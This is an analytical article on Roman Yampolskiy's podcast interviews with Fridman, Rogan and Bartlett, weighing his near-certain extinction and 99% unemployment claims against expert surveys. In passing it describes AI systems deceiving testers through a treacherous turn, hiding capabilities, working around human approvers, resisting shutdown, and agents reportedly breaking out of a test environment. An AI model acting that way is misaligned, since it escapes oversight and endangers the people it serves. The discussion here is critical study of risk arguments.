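# Roman Yampolskiy's podcast interviews on AI risk, 2024 to 2025

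## Who Roman Yampolskiy is and what the 2024 Lex Fridman interview argued

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. He believes that nobody will be able to control an AI much smarter than people, and that building one would almost certainly end badly for humanity. He had published versions of this view for years before three long podcast interviews brought it to a mass audience: with Lex Fridman on 2 June 2024, with Joe Rogan on 3 July 2025, and with Steven Bartlett on The Diary of a CEO on 4 September 2025. Press coverage of the interviews focused mostly on his claim of a near-100% chance that AI wipes out humanity and his forecast of 99% unemployment.

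### From casino security to impossibility

Yampolskiy earned a doctorate at the University at Buffalo in 2008, with a thesis on detecting computer intruders by their behaviour, and joined the University of Louisville the same year. His early research dealt with casino security and poker bots, programs that pose as human players online. These bots are a small-scale example of a problem in his later work, software that hides what it is from the people checking it.

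Yampolskiy at first thought that engineers could make AI safe. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering* (2011), he challenged researchers to build systems that could prove themselves safe even while repeatedly improving themselves. He and Fox issued a similar challenge in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, for systems with human-friendly values. By March 2021 he had changed his mind. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021), he recalled starting with "a lot of belief that it can be done", then finding that each component of a solution was either known to be impossible or very likely impossible in practice. It is unclear, for example, what control would even mean. A machine that follows orders literally will carry them out in ways nobody wanted, like a genie granting wishes. If the machine knows better than its owner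 and acts on that knowledge, the owner may be pleased but is no longer in charge. A machine that mixes the two approaches can steer whoever it consults.

The 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* collects these arguments, and a survey article lists about 50 impossibility results from various fields. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) describes them as unsolvable problems in controlling AI. Yampolskiy was more careful with Fridman, saying that they "may or may not be relevant" and that there are too few researchers to check them all.

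Yampolskiy also claims to have named the field. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) date the coinage of "AI safety" to 2010 (the second author is evidently a joke about Microsoft's software). They note a 1995 paper on "Safe AI" and allow that someone may have used "AI safety" informally before 2010, but write that, as far as they know, Yampolskiy was the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication and to make it popular. Schoon (2003), in the mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, shows an earlier informal use, quoting the researcher Bill Hibbard on "the proper domain for ensuring AI safety". *Alignment and safety part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, dates the term's adoption to around 2015 and does not mention Yampolskiy. So he was an early user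 and promoter of the phrase, possibly the first in a reviewed paper, but the university's statement that he "literally coined" it goes too far.

### The terms, and the figure with eight nines

Yampolskiy gave Fridman roughly these definitions. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting how proteins fold. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can do any task that a human can, and superintelligence is better than all humans in all domains. He complained that people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

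P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Speakers differ on which catastrophe they mean and by when. *List of p(doom) values*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, warns that people often leave out the time horizon and that some count a collapse of society or an AI-made plague as doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds loss of control over society to these meanings. Even some prominent pessimists dislike such estimates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that predicts extinction, states concerns about assigning a p(doom) at all.

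Yampolskiy's own figure first drew wide notice as a reply to Elon Musk. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI ends humanity at "about 10% or 20% or something like that". Business Insider asked Yampolskiy to respond, and he called Musk's estimate too low. He put the chance at 99.999999%, according to TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*, which summarises the Business Insider report. That report had appeared by 1 April 2024, when The News International's *Elon Musk issues fresh AI warning* (2024) retold it. Read literally, the figure leaves humanity one chance in a hundred million. TweakTown gives his reason, that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI, but no calculation, and guesses that he was raising an alarm more than making a forecast.

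Two months later, Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone who puts p(doom) at "99.99 and many more nines percent", compared with 1 to 20% for the engineers Fridman usually talks to. Yampolskiy himself never gives a probability of doom in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. He says "99.9" more than an hour in, when discussing how close mathematical proofs can bring software to perfect safety. However, Altchek reported in the Business Insider article *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* that Yampolskiy had told Fridman the chance was 99.9% "within the next hundred years".

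The mistake attached a time limit to his percentage, which he had declined to do when Fridman asked. It did not exaggerate his pessimism, since he had given a higher number in the spring. In September 2026, Axios gave his figure as 99.99%. The chance of survival implied by the lowest of these numbers is 100,000 times the chance implied by the highest, which suggests that nobody, perhaps including Yampolskiy, treats them as measurements.

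### The case he made to Fridman

Fridman opened by asking how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy all human civilization. Yampolskiy asked for a time frame, and Fridman said a hundred years. Yampolskiy replied that controlling superintelligence means building a "perpetual safety machine", which he said is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers may do a good job with the next few versions of GPT, he said, but the systems keep learning, eventually modify themselves, and encounter people who want to misuse them, so they must stay safe after every change, indefinitely. He then reframed the question, asking what the chances are of creating the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs, and keeping it that way for a century or more.

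Yampolskiy argues that AI safety has to work on the first try because humanity can't be replaced, whereas the owner of a hacked bank account can get a new password and a new card. He and Spellchecker had drawn the same contrast in 2016, and he repeated it in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018). On this argument, cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, but AI safety has to reduce it to zero, which is impossible because every security system eventually fails. The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds. Physicists rule out perpetual motion machines with the laws of thermodynamics, but the evidence in the 2016 paper for its "Fundamental Theorem of Security" is a long list of picked locks, robbed vaults and hacked computers, which shows a good historical pattern but doesn't prove the rule.

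Yampolskiy made a more technical version of the argument when he and Fridman discussed verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. He had once proposed verification as the answer. It works for small programs with fixed code, but a program that rewrites itself can invalidate an earlier proof or store part of its code where the checker doesn't inspect it. The checker is also software, so it needs its own checker, and so on without end. He praised *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal along these lines by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, but said it would not be a permanent solution, because a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will eventually hit a problem.

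A system making a billion decisions a second for a century would make about three quintillion decisions, so even an error rate of one in a trillion would leave about three million errors. That calculation doesn't show how many of the errors would kill anyone. Fridman had already raised this problem, objecting that getting a chatbot to do something unintended is far from hurting billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that damage is proportionate to capability, so a system able to affect all of humanity fails on that scale. His reply addresses how bad a failure could be without establishing how bad most failures would be.

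Yampolskiy would not say how a superintelligence might kill everyone. When Fridman asked for possible ways, Yampolskiy mentioned nanotechnology, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons as the standard answers, but said Fridman was really asking how Yampolskiy would do it, which was not that interesting. Fridman thought the options were limited and that people could defend against them. Yampolskiy said that squirrels planning to kill humans would have a set of methods in mind, but would never consider the ones that people could come up with.

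The squirrel analogy makes the claim impossible to check in detail. Yampolskiy also answered that he should not have to supply the detail. Car makers and drug companies, he said, have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, while AI companies deploy what they like and leave critics to explain how it will kill everyone. Someone with a p(doom) far below his could accept that point and want the same rule for AI.

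### Death, suffering and the loss of meaning

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman suggested that most undesirable futures do not involve death, and that people might instead live like squirrels in a zoo, fed dopamine and kept busy. Yampolskiy did not disagree, and described three kinds of bad outcome. In existential risk (X-risk) everyone is dead, and in suffering risk (S-risk) everyone wishes they were dead. I-risk is the loss of *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what gives a life its purpose, which he described as work that a person is good at, that pays, and that society needs. Machines that do every job better would take that away, and he expected this within one generation.

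To illustrate S-risk, Yampolskiy imagined a malevolent person using AI to torture people for as long as possible, after a cure for ageing means they no longer die of old age. Fridman doubted that even history's worst figures had tried to maximise suffering, since most seem to have thought they were doing good. Yampolskiy pointed to school shooters and people who lack empathy altogether.

Yampolskiy's famous number expresses near-certainty of a bad outcome, but nothing in the interview indicates how he would divide it among the different possibilities. The episode's opening line, "I don't see a good outcome long-term for humanity", covers humans surviving as if in a zoo as well as extinction. In his introduction, Fridman refers to AGI destroying civilization and, a sentence later, to AGI killing all humans.

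Yampolskiy made one constructive proposal, which was to give each person a private virtual universe so that people would not have to agree on what an AI should value. Nobody would have to compromise on room temperature, and two religions that claim the same holy site could each have a copy. Engineers would align each world with the one person living in it instead of aligning an AI with eight billion people at once. Fridman called this giving up on value alignment and wondered whether people need conflict to understand themselves. Yampolskiy accepted that the worlds could include some discomfort, but not the torture of children. A more serious problem is that the system running all these universes would have to be kept safe and under control. Yampolskiy called this "substrate alignment" and said it was the only problem left to solve, but it looks very much like the control problem that he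 considers unsolvable.

Yampolskiy was less sure about when AGI would arrive than his reputation suggests. "I don't know for sure," he said, then cited prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as pointing to AGI in 2026. He added that he had heard the same from the heads of AI companies. Fridman asked what the bettors meant by AGI and how such forecasts had done on self-driving cars. Yampolskiy answered that even if the markets were wrong, they were the best estimate available. Fridman's question about definitions was fair, because definitions differ. *My AI Opinions*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance at 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. Yampolskiy's definition was harder to meet because it also included physical labour. But he also told Fridman that current systems already beat the average person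 across common tasks, and that by this looser definition AGI had arrived.

### Fridman's objections

Fridman repeatedly objected that AI improves in steps, and that a system that helps write emails does not become one that destroys civilization from one version to the next, so people will see the dangers coming and build defences. Yampolskiy replied that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, so a model that became superintelligent two months into a nine-month training run would already be dangerous by the time anyone tested it. Fridman said that experience with GPT-4 gives some intuition about GPT-5, and that he was struggling with the idea of hidden abilities vastly greater than the visible ones. Yampolskiy mentioned savants, who can multiply 20-digit numbers in their heads, an ability that goes unnoticed if no one thinks to ask about it. But Fridman's doubt was about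 how far hidden abilities could exceed visible ones, and a talent for multiplication is harmless.

Yampolskiy's better answer was what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, where a system behaves well while it is weak and changes its conduct once it is strong. Testers can catch a system in a lie, but no test can establish that it will never start lying. The system need not plan the change from the outset, just as an employee who is honest under a boss may act differently after becoming the boss. Yampolskiy thought such a system might wait a decade, making backups and gathering resources. Fridman objected that people would need decades to trust an AI with power grids or the economy. Yampolskiy replied that he had not seen that kind of patience. He said people would demand the AI if it got better results, and that it could hack its way in if they refused.

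Yampolskiy said of defences, "We can definitely keep up for a while," but not indefinitely, because the defender has to cover everything and the attacker needs only one way in. He granted that all this might take decades. Fridman took that as good news for safety research, but Yampolskiy disagreed, because money improves capability much more reliably than it improves safety. Ten times the computing power gives a better model, while ten times the budget for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, would not give ten times the safety. A typical safety paper, he said, proposes a toy solution and finds ten new problems. Better research could overturn this observation about the research record up to 2024, but it could not overturn an impossibility result.

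Fridman also raised the views of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses such fears. LeCun argues that people decide what AI becomes because they build it, and that open research is the best way to find the risks. Yampolskiy said that people had this control when programmers wrote the rules by hand, but that developers now supply data and computing power, let a system grow like a plant, and study it afterwards. He conceded that open-source software had a fine history, but argued that sharing agents, which make their own decisions, would not be safe in the way that sharing tools had been.

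Fridman said that he had seen no significant damage from AI so far and that a first dramatic accident would wake everyone up. Yampolskiy disagreed and compared accidents to vaccines. If an accident killed twelve people, he argued, everyone else would still be here and development would continue. Fridman also doubted that a company would want a system it could not control, since it could not profit from one. Yampolskiy described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by being slightly ahead and so takes a risk that all of them would be better off avoiding.

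Yampolskiy wanted companies to keep building narrow systems, which he thought could deliver most of the benefits, and to stop work on superintelligence until somebody shows how to explain, predict, verify and control it. If that proves impossible, the pause would become a permanent ban. He did not expect anyone to listen. Near the end, Fridman asked what gave him hope. "I could be wrong," Yampolskiy said. "I've been wrong before." When Fridman pressed him on what might have happened by 2124 to make him wrong, he suggested a catastrophe that stops the production of advanced chips, aliens who hand over a friendly superintelligence, or a way of building AI without neural networks that avoids all the problems he had described. Researchers could work on only the last of these, and he said he did not see how it would avoid those problems.

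## The Joe Rogan interview of July 2025 and the case for near-certain extinction

A year after talking to Fridman, Yampolskiy made the same argument to the comedian and podcast host Joe Rogan. Within ninety seconds they were discussing the probability of extinction. Rogan said that people with money in AI tell him it will be good for everyone, while people like Yampolskiy tell him the opposite. Yampolskiy replied that the heads of the AI companies are all on record as saying AI will kill us. He called their p(doom) "insanely high", mentioning 30%, though he said it was not as high as his own.

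Rogan then supplied the number himself, saying "But yours is, like, 99.9," according to Speak's *#2345*, a machine-made transcript with many small errors. Yampolskiy answered, "It's another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely. It's impossible." Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* correctly comments that he "didn't disagree", but he also replaced p(doom), a guess about what will happen, with a claim about whether it is possible to guarantee control of a superintelligence forever.

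Yampolskiy responded in a similar way two hours later. He had been describing how the United States and China might both slow down, and Rogan asked whether this was the 0.0001% chance of getting out alive. "That's actually me being wrong about my proofs," Yampolskiy said. As he described it, the 0.0001% covers only the chance that his own reasoning is wrong, not the chance that people stop in time or get lucky.

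### What else he told Rogan

Rogan said that if he were an AI, he would hide his abilities. Yampolskiy agreed that nobody would know, and added that some people think it is already happening. Moments earlier, Yampolskiy had said that he didn't think current systems were capable of that sort of strategic planning yet. Gizmodo opens its article with this idea and credits it to Yampolskiy, but Rogan raised it, and Yampolskiy attributed it to others.

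Yampolskiy was more interested in how AI could take over without attacking. He said a system can become a little more useful every year until people rely on it for everything, and then "we'll surrender control without ever voting on it". As an example, he said he relies on satellite navigation and can no longer find his own way home. He argued that as the systems improve, a person who still has to approve each decision becomes a "biological bottleneck", and the system eventually works around them. Rogan wondered whether people could survive by merging with the machines through brain implants. Yampolskiy called that plan "extinction with extra steps" and asked what a human would contribute to a superintelligence.

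Yampolskiy accepted the usual short-term argument for racing to build AI, that whoever has the better AI will win wars. But in the long term, he thought it made no difference whether Americans, Chinese or Russians built a superintelligence, because none of them would control it. He didn't expect any company to drop out of the race, since investors would replace a chief executive who refused to continue. He also admitted that he would probably accept if a lab offered him $100 million to be its safety director, and that this would be the wrong decision.

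Rogan and Yampolskiy spent roughly half an hour discussing whether the world is a computer simulation. Yampolskiy thinks it very likely is, but this has no bearing on the extinction figure.

Yampolskiy said that computer scientists usually start by working out whether a problem is solvable, but that nobody except him has done this for controlling superintelligence. He says the problem is unsolvable and has challenged other researchers to show otherwise with a proof, a patent or a paper in *Nature*. By his account, his work gets good reviews but no engagement, and nobody has published a refutation. When he reduces the claim to saying that nobody can guarantee the safety and security of any software, colleagues tell him that everyone already knows that.

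That reply explains the missing refutations rather well, since few computer scientists would try to refute a statement they regard as common sense. They instead dispute the step from that statement to everybody dying, for which Yampolskiy offers analogies rather than a proof.

He also proposed a cash prize for a working control method, modelled on Bitcoin. He infers that Bitcoin is secure because nobody has broken it, even though doing so would yield about a trillion dollars. Similarly, an unclaimed safety prize would suggest that nobody has a solution. Bitcoin is an odd example for him to choose, because he is treating years of survival under attack as good evidence of security without asking for a guarantee against every future attack. He could answer that Bitcoin has only had to withstand human attackers. Still, the example shows that a system can work for a long time without a guarantee.

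### Do surveys of experts give 30%?

Yampolskiy used the 30% figure twice. At the start of the interview he attributed it to the heads of AI companies (Gizmodo quotes him as saying "20 to 30 percent" there, but the transcript has only 30%). Twelve minutes later he said that Nobel and Turing Award winners were warning of it, and that 30% "is what surveys of machine learning experts are giving us right now".

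The largest such survey available when he spoke, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), doesn't give 30%. It reported answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Each researcher received one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random.

| What the researcher had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
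|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answer closest to 30% is the 75th percentile on the question about losing control. The median was 10%, and the 25th and 75th percentiles were 29 percentage points apart, so the 75th percentile was somewhere between 29% and 39%. Some machine learning researchers therefore do put the risk at around 30%, but that is well above the median.

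Yampolskiy may have been thinking of a different group. In early 2023, the figures circulating were 5 to 10% for the median machine learning researcher and about 30% for the average person working on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want. People who choose that work are already more worried. Among 59 leaders and thinkers on existential risk who answered a poll in February 2026, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, but the question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100.

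The 5% figure is also open to question. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and the wording of the questions clearly affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet respondents gave it higher estimates. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times apart, depending on whether they first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

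Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey, but AI Impacts, which runs it, defends the method in its *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so a higher response rate among worried researchers can't explain that figure. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon.

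Estimates since then vary with who is answering. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40 to 60% band to a similar question before the event began. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10% from 241 models, though these estimates are hardly independent of human opinion because the models were trained on human writing.

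None of this gets close to 99.9%. A 30% chance of extinction leaves a 70% chance of survival, which is 700 times the 0.1% that Yampolskiy's estimate leaves. Yampolskiy told Rogan to listen to experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate he gave as "fifty fifty". That estimate is a good reason to worry about AI, but it does little to support Yampolskiy's much higher one.

### From "no guarantee" to "near-certain"

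Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence forever, extinction would still require that somebody builds one, control of it actually fails, the failure kills everyone, and nobody stops it in time. He touched on all four conditions with Rogan, and he was less certain about several of them than his estimate of the probability of extinction implies.

Near the end of the interview, Yampolskiy said, "It's not too late." He thought self-interest might persuade the leaders of the big labs, who are young and rich, to agree not to build superintelligence. If such an agreement has even a 5% chance of preventing superintelligence, p(doom) can't be above 95%. His higher figure could be consistent with this if it means the chance of doom once somebody has built a superintelligence. I think that is the most charitable reading, and probably the one he would choose.

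However, it answers a different question from the surveys, which asked about AI's future as a whole. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark about the 0.0001%, which did not allow for the possibility of people stopping in time.

Whether control would actually fail is partly an empirical question. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, and the evaluator METR investigated the incident that August. The break-in showed that AI agents can escape the limits their developers set, but not that such escapes are impossible to correct or lead to extinction.

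Yampolskiy called losing control and coming to harm "separate problems". "You can lose control and be quite happy," he told Rogan, like an animal in a very good zoo. He gave reasons to expect the worse result. A superintelligence might see people as dangerous because they could switch it off or build a rival. Or it might care as little about them as builders do about the ants on a plot of land, and heat or cool the planet to suit its own needs. But he kept adding that he couldn't predict what it would do, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with 99.9% confidence that it would kill everyone. The ant comparison supports his case only if the system is indifferent to people, and that too needs an argument.

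If the four steps are independent, each has to be about 99.975% likely for their combined probability to reach 99.9%. At 90% each, which is already very pessimistic, the combined probability is 66%. The same calculation applies if the steps aren't independent, provided each probability is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened.

Yampolskiy's best answer is that the safety mechanism would have to work "indefinitely", because a superintelligence would build a more capable successor, which would build another, and so on. A constant risk of 6.7% a year gives a cumulative risk of 99.9% over a century, but a constant risk of 1% a year gives 63% and would take nearly 700 years to reach 99.9%.

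But the annual risk need not be constant. If it started at 1% and halved every decade, the total risk would never pass about 18%. Yampolskiy expects the annual risk to rise instead, because he thinks AI capability is growing faster than exponentially while safety grows at best in proportion to the money spent on it. The total therefore depends heavily on whether the annual risk rises or falls after the first few years, which an impossibility proof can't determine.

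His own numerical example has the same gap. He told Rogan that if a system makes one mistake in a billion decisions, and makes a billion decisions a minute, "in ten minutes, you are screwed". Ten minutes would bring ten mistakes on average, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%, but his conclusion assumes that a mistake is fatal. At that rate, the system would make about 53 million mistakes in a century. If one mistake in a billion killed everyone, the chance of extinction over the century would be about 5%. If it were one in 7.6 million, the chance would be 99.9%. The whole forecast depends on this fraction, and nobody knows whether it is close to either figure.

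Rogan put the chance of an error in Yampolskiy's proofs at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and Yampolskiy did not dispute the number. But Yampolskiy once believed that the problem could be solved. Since he has already changed his mind on this exact question, he should put the chance of error much higher.

### The critics and the replies

Much of the published criticism is about forecasts of this kind, not about Yampolskiy. In response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the philosopher Will MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at around 1 to 40%, which he called high but not extremely high. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, also criticized the book in an essay, calling such accounts unfalsifiable stories of doom.

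The Mechanize complaint applies to only part of what Yampolskiy says. He has said that a published control method that survives expert review would prove him wrong about control. His extinction forecast is much harder to test. He won't say how extinction would happen, and a long run of good behaviour by AI systems wouldn't count against the forecast, since he expects a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong.

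*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy's estimate, given there as 99%, with that of Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is effectively zero, and examines why they differ. It doesn't examine Yampolskiy's proofs. Many of the AI experts surveyed knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, so some low estimates may come from people who have never encountered the arguments, which mildly supports his case. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher estimates. Neither result suggests that studying the subject brings people to 99.9%.

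When Rogan mentioned that the investor Marc Andreessen and others call this fearmongering about a worst case, Yampolskiy agreed that it was the worst case. He said that considering the worst case is standard in computer science and cryptography, and that he is "ready for the best case" if anyone can deliver it. This is a sound rule for engineers. A cryptographer who finds that an attacker could break a cipher advises people not to use it without waiting to learn how likely the attack is. But the cryptographer hasn't shown that somebody will break the cipher, and would not put a probability of 99.9% on it. Worst-case analysis can justify refusing to build a superintelligence without a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't consider probabilities, so it can't also supply the odds of disaster.

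The other reply is that the exact number hardly matters, since much smaller risks are already unacceptable. Yampolskiy made a similar point about the company heads' 30% estimate, which he called "a little too much". A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 400 million deaths, and no regulator would license a drug or a reactor with that risk. This is a good argument for much of the caution he wants, even if his forecast is wildly overconfident.

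The probability of extinction matters for deciding what to do. If extinction is almost certain once anyone builds a superintelligence, preventing anyone from building one is nearly the only thing worth attempting, and research on making it safer is close to a waste of time. Yampolskiy compared that research to making better batteries and thicker wires for a perpetual motion machine. If the risk is somewhere in MacAskill's range, many partial measures are worth having, because each could reduce the risk by a few percentage points. MacAskill wants to try all of them at once. When Rogan asked what could be done, Yampolskiy supported "everyone trying everything", including new laws, limits on computing power, and people contacting their politicians.

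## The Diary of a CEO interview of September 2025 and the forecast of 99 per cent unemployment

Two months after the Rogan interview, Yampolskiy appeared on The Diary of a CEO, the podcast of the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. When Bartlett asked how likely a catastrophe was, Yampolskiy gave no number. The number people remembered was his forecast of 99% unemployment.

### The forecast and its qualification

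Yampolskiy's forecast starts with AGI arriving by 2027, a date he credited to prediction markets and the heads of the AI labs. In 2024 he had told Fridman that the same kinds of sources pointed to 2026, so the date had slipped by a year in fifteen months. He said AGI would first automate everything people do on a computer, and humanoid robots would take over physical work about five years later. *AI expert says it’s ‘not a question’ that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes him as saying he was "not talking about 10% unemployment, which is scary, but 99%". He expected the only remaining jobs to be those where the customer prefers a human.

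The "five years" could end in 2030, the year in the episode's title, if counted from the interview, or in 2032 if counted from AGI in 2027.

He also rejected the usual advice to retrain, saying that if all jobs are going, "there is no plan B". People used to tell artists to learn to code, he said, but then AI learned to code. The next advice was to become a prompt engineer, someone who writes instructions for AI systems, and he said AI had got better at that too.

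But in the same answer, Yampolskiy said that machines will not necessarily take a job just because they can do it. He noted that video phones existed for decades before most people used one, so there may be "a lot more time" with jobs as they are now. Burleigh reports the 99% without this qualification. With it, Yampolskiy is predicting only that machines will soon be able to do nearly every job, and he leaves open when employers will use them to do so.

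The video phone example allows for a delay of about 40 years. AT&T launched a commercial Picturephone service in 1970, and video calls became ordinary only around 2010. A similar delay after 2027 would put mass unemployment in the late 2060s. But the comparison probably exaggerates the delay, because a video phone is useless until other people have one, whereas a company that replaces a worker with software saves money even if no other company does.

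Yampolskiy himself departed from the qualified version of the forecast. He said the only question about AI taking people's jobs was "how soon before you [are] fired", which is a claim about what employers will do.

He also claimed that existing models could already replace 60% of jobs. If that was true in September 2025, employers were passing up large savings. Either the models could not do those jobs from start to finish, or something other than capability was holding employers back. The second explanation is consistent with his video phone example, but the same obstacle could also keep employers from automating 99% of jobs.

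Yampolskiy thought providing income would be easy, because free labour would create enough wealth to support everyone. He thought it would be harder for people to find meaning, the loss of which he had called I-risk with Fridman, and to fill an extra 60 or 80 hours a week. He may well be right about meaning, but he makes providing income sound too easy. The wealth would still have to be distributed, and people who no longer have work to withhold would have less power to demand a share. Burleigh notes that he was unsure where the money would come from.

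### Tools and replacement workers

People have often predicted that new machines would cause mass unemployment. In 1978 the BBC programme *Horizon* warned that microprocessors would eliminate millions of jobs and asked why nobody was talking about it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Microprocessors did eliminate jobs, but people found others.

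Yampolskiy responds to this history by arguing that earlier inventions were tools. A tool makes a worker more productive but still needs someone to use it, so displaced workers could move to jobs the machine couldn't do. AGI would itself be a worker, able to do any new job it created and to invent the next one.

This is a good argument, and pointing to past inventions doesn't refute it. New jobs saved workers in the past because people could do them and machines couldn't. If a machine can do any task as well as a person and for less money, new tasks won't save workers, however many appear. But the argument depends entirely on that condition. A system that does 90% of a job and needs a person for the rest is still a tool, even if it is a very powerful one.

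An economic objection to the forecast also applies, even if AI is better than people at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce $500 worth of drug design or $40 worth of bookkeeping. While computing is scarce, its owner will use it for drug design, and the human bookkeeper keeps the job despite being worse at it. The job is safe only until computing is plentiful enough for both uses. After that, the bookkeeper's pay falls towards the cost of having a machine do the work, which could be far too little to live on. So Yampolskiy could be right that most people would be unable to earn a living from work, even if some very low-paid jobs remained.

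### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the economists' view. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 forecasters with strong track records, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants gave overall forecasts for the US economy, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030.

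The rapid scenario is close to Yampolskiy's forecast of what AI will be able to do. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can assist in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Even assuming it happens, their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6%.

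The official unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is looking for work. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, so people who give up looking are not counted. The table therefore also shows the participation rate, which is the share of adults in the labour force, and the share of adults in work, calculated from the two rates. The rows for Yampolskiy and for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, assume that participation stays at its November 2026 level.

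| | Unemployment | Participation | Adults in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2026 | 4.0% | 61.8% | 59% |
| Economists' forecast for 2030 | 5% | 61% | 58% |
| Economists' forecast for 2030 if AI progress is rapid | 6% | 59% | 56% |
| Amodei's upper figure | 20% | 61.8% | 49% |
| Yampolskiy's figure | 99% | 61.8% | 0.6% |

The economists expected such small effects mainly because they thought adoption would be slow, as it was with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. Many also cited the cost and scarcity of energy, chips and data centres. Karger and colleagues add that automating some tasks often makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The economists also expected growth in jobs that involve physical presence and human contact, such as personal care and health. If AI progress is rapid, they expect care and service work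 to make up 57% of the labour force by 2050.

That last forecast conflicts with Yampolskiy's estimate that the jobs left because people prefer a human would make up about 1% of the total. That share could grow. If machines make everything else cheap, people will have more to spend on what they still want from a person, such as nursing, teaching or live music. He is right that this demand would remain, but he gives no reason to think it would support only one worker in a hundred.

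Still, 6% unemployment is a surprisingly calm forecast for a world where machines are as cheap as people and better at most tasks. It might be right for 2030, because in the scenario such machines may arrive only shortly before then. It is harder to believe for 2050, for which the economists' median forecast was still 6%, although they expected labour force participation to have fallen to 55%. They were also much less certain than you would think from the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress, about one-seventh of the probability was on participation below 45%.

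The sample is also small. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took about eight hours. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, but could not adjust for other factors that make someone willing to complete such a long survey.

Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Someone could therefore accept every date in Yampolskiy's timeline and still reject his forecast of 99 per cent unemployment.

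In a May 2026 poll of economists described by Chicago Booth Review, almost two-thirds of the responses, weighted by confidence, were "uncertain" on whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. A quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed. Many people who don't fear extinction from AI are also concerned about jobs. Yann LeCun, who dismisses Yampolskiy's larger fears, signed a statement warning of large-scale job displacement, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’*.

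### Amodei's 20%

In the best-known warning from inside the industry, Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. He was describing a severe recession, roughly on the scale of the 1930s at the upper end, while Yampolskiy's forecast of 99% unemployment described the end of almost all paid work.

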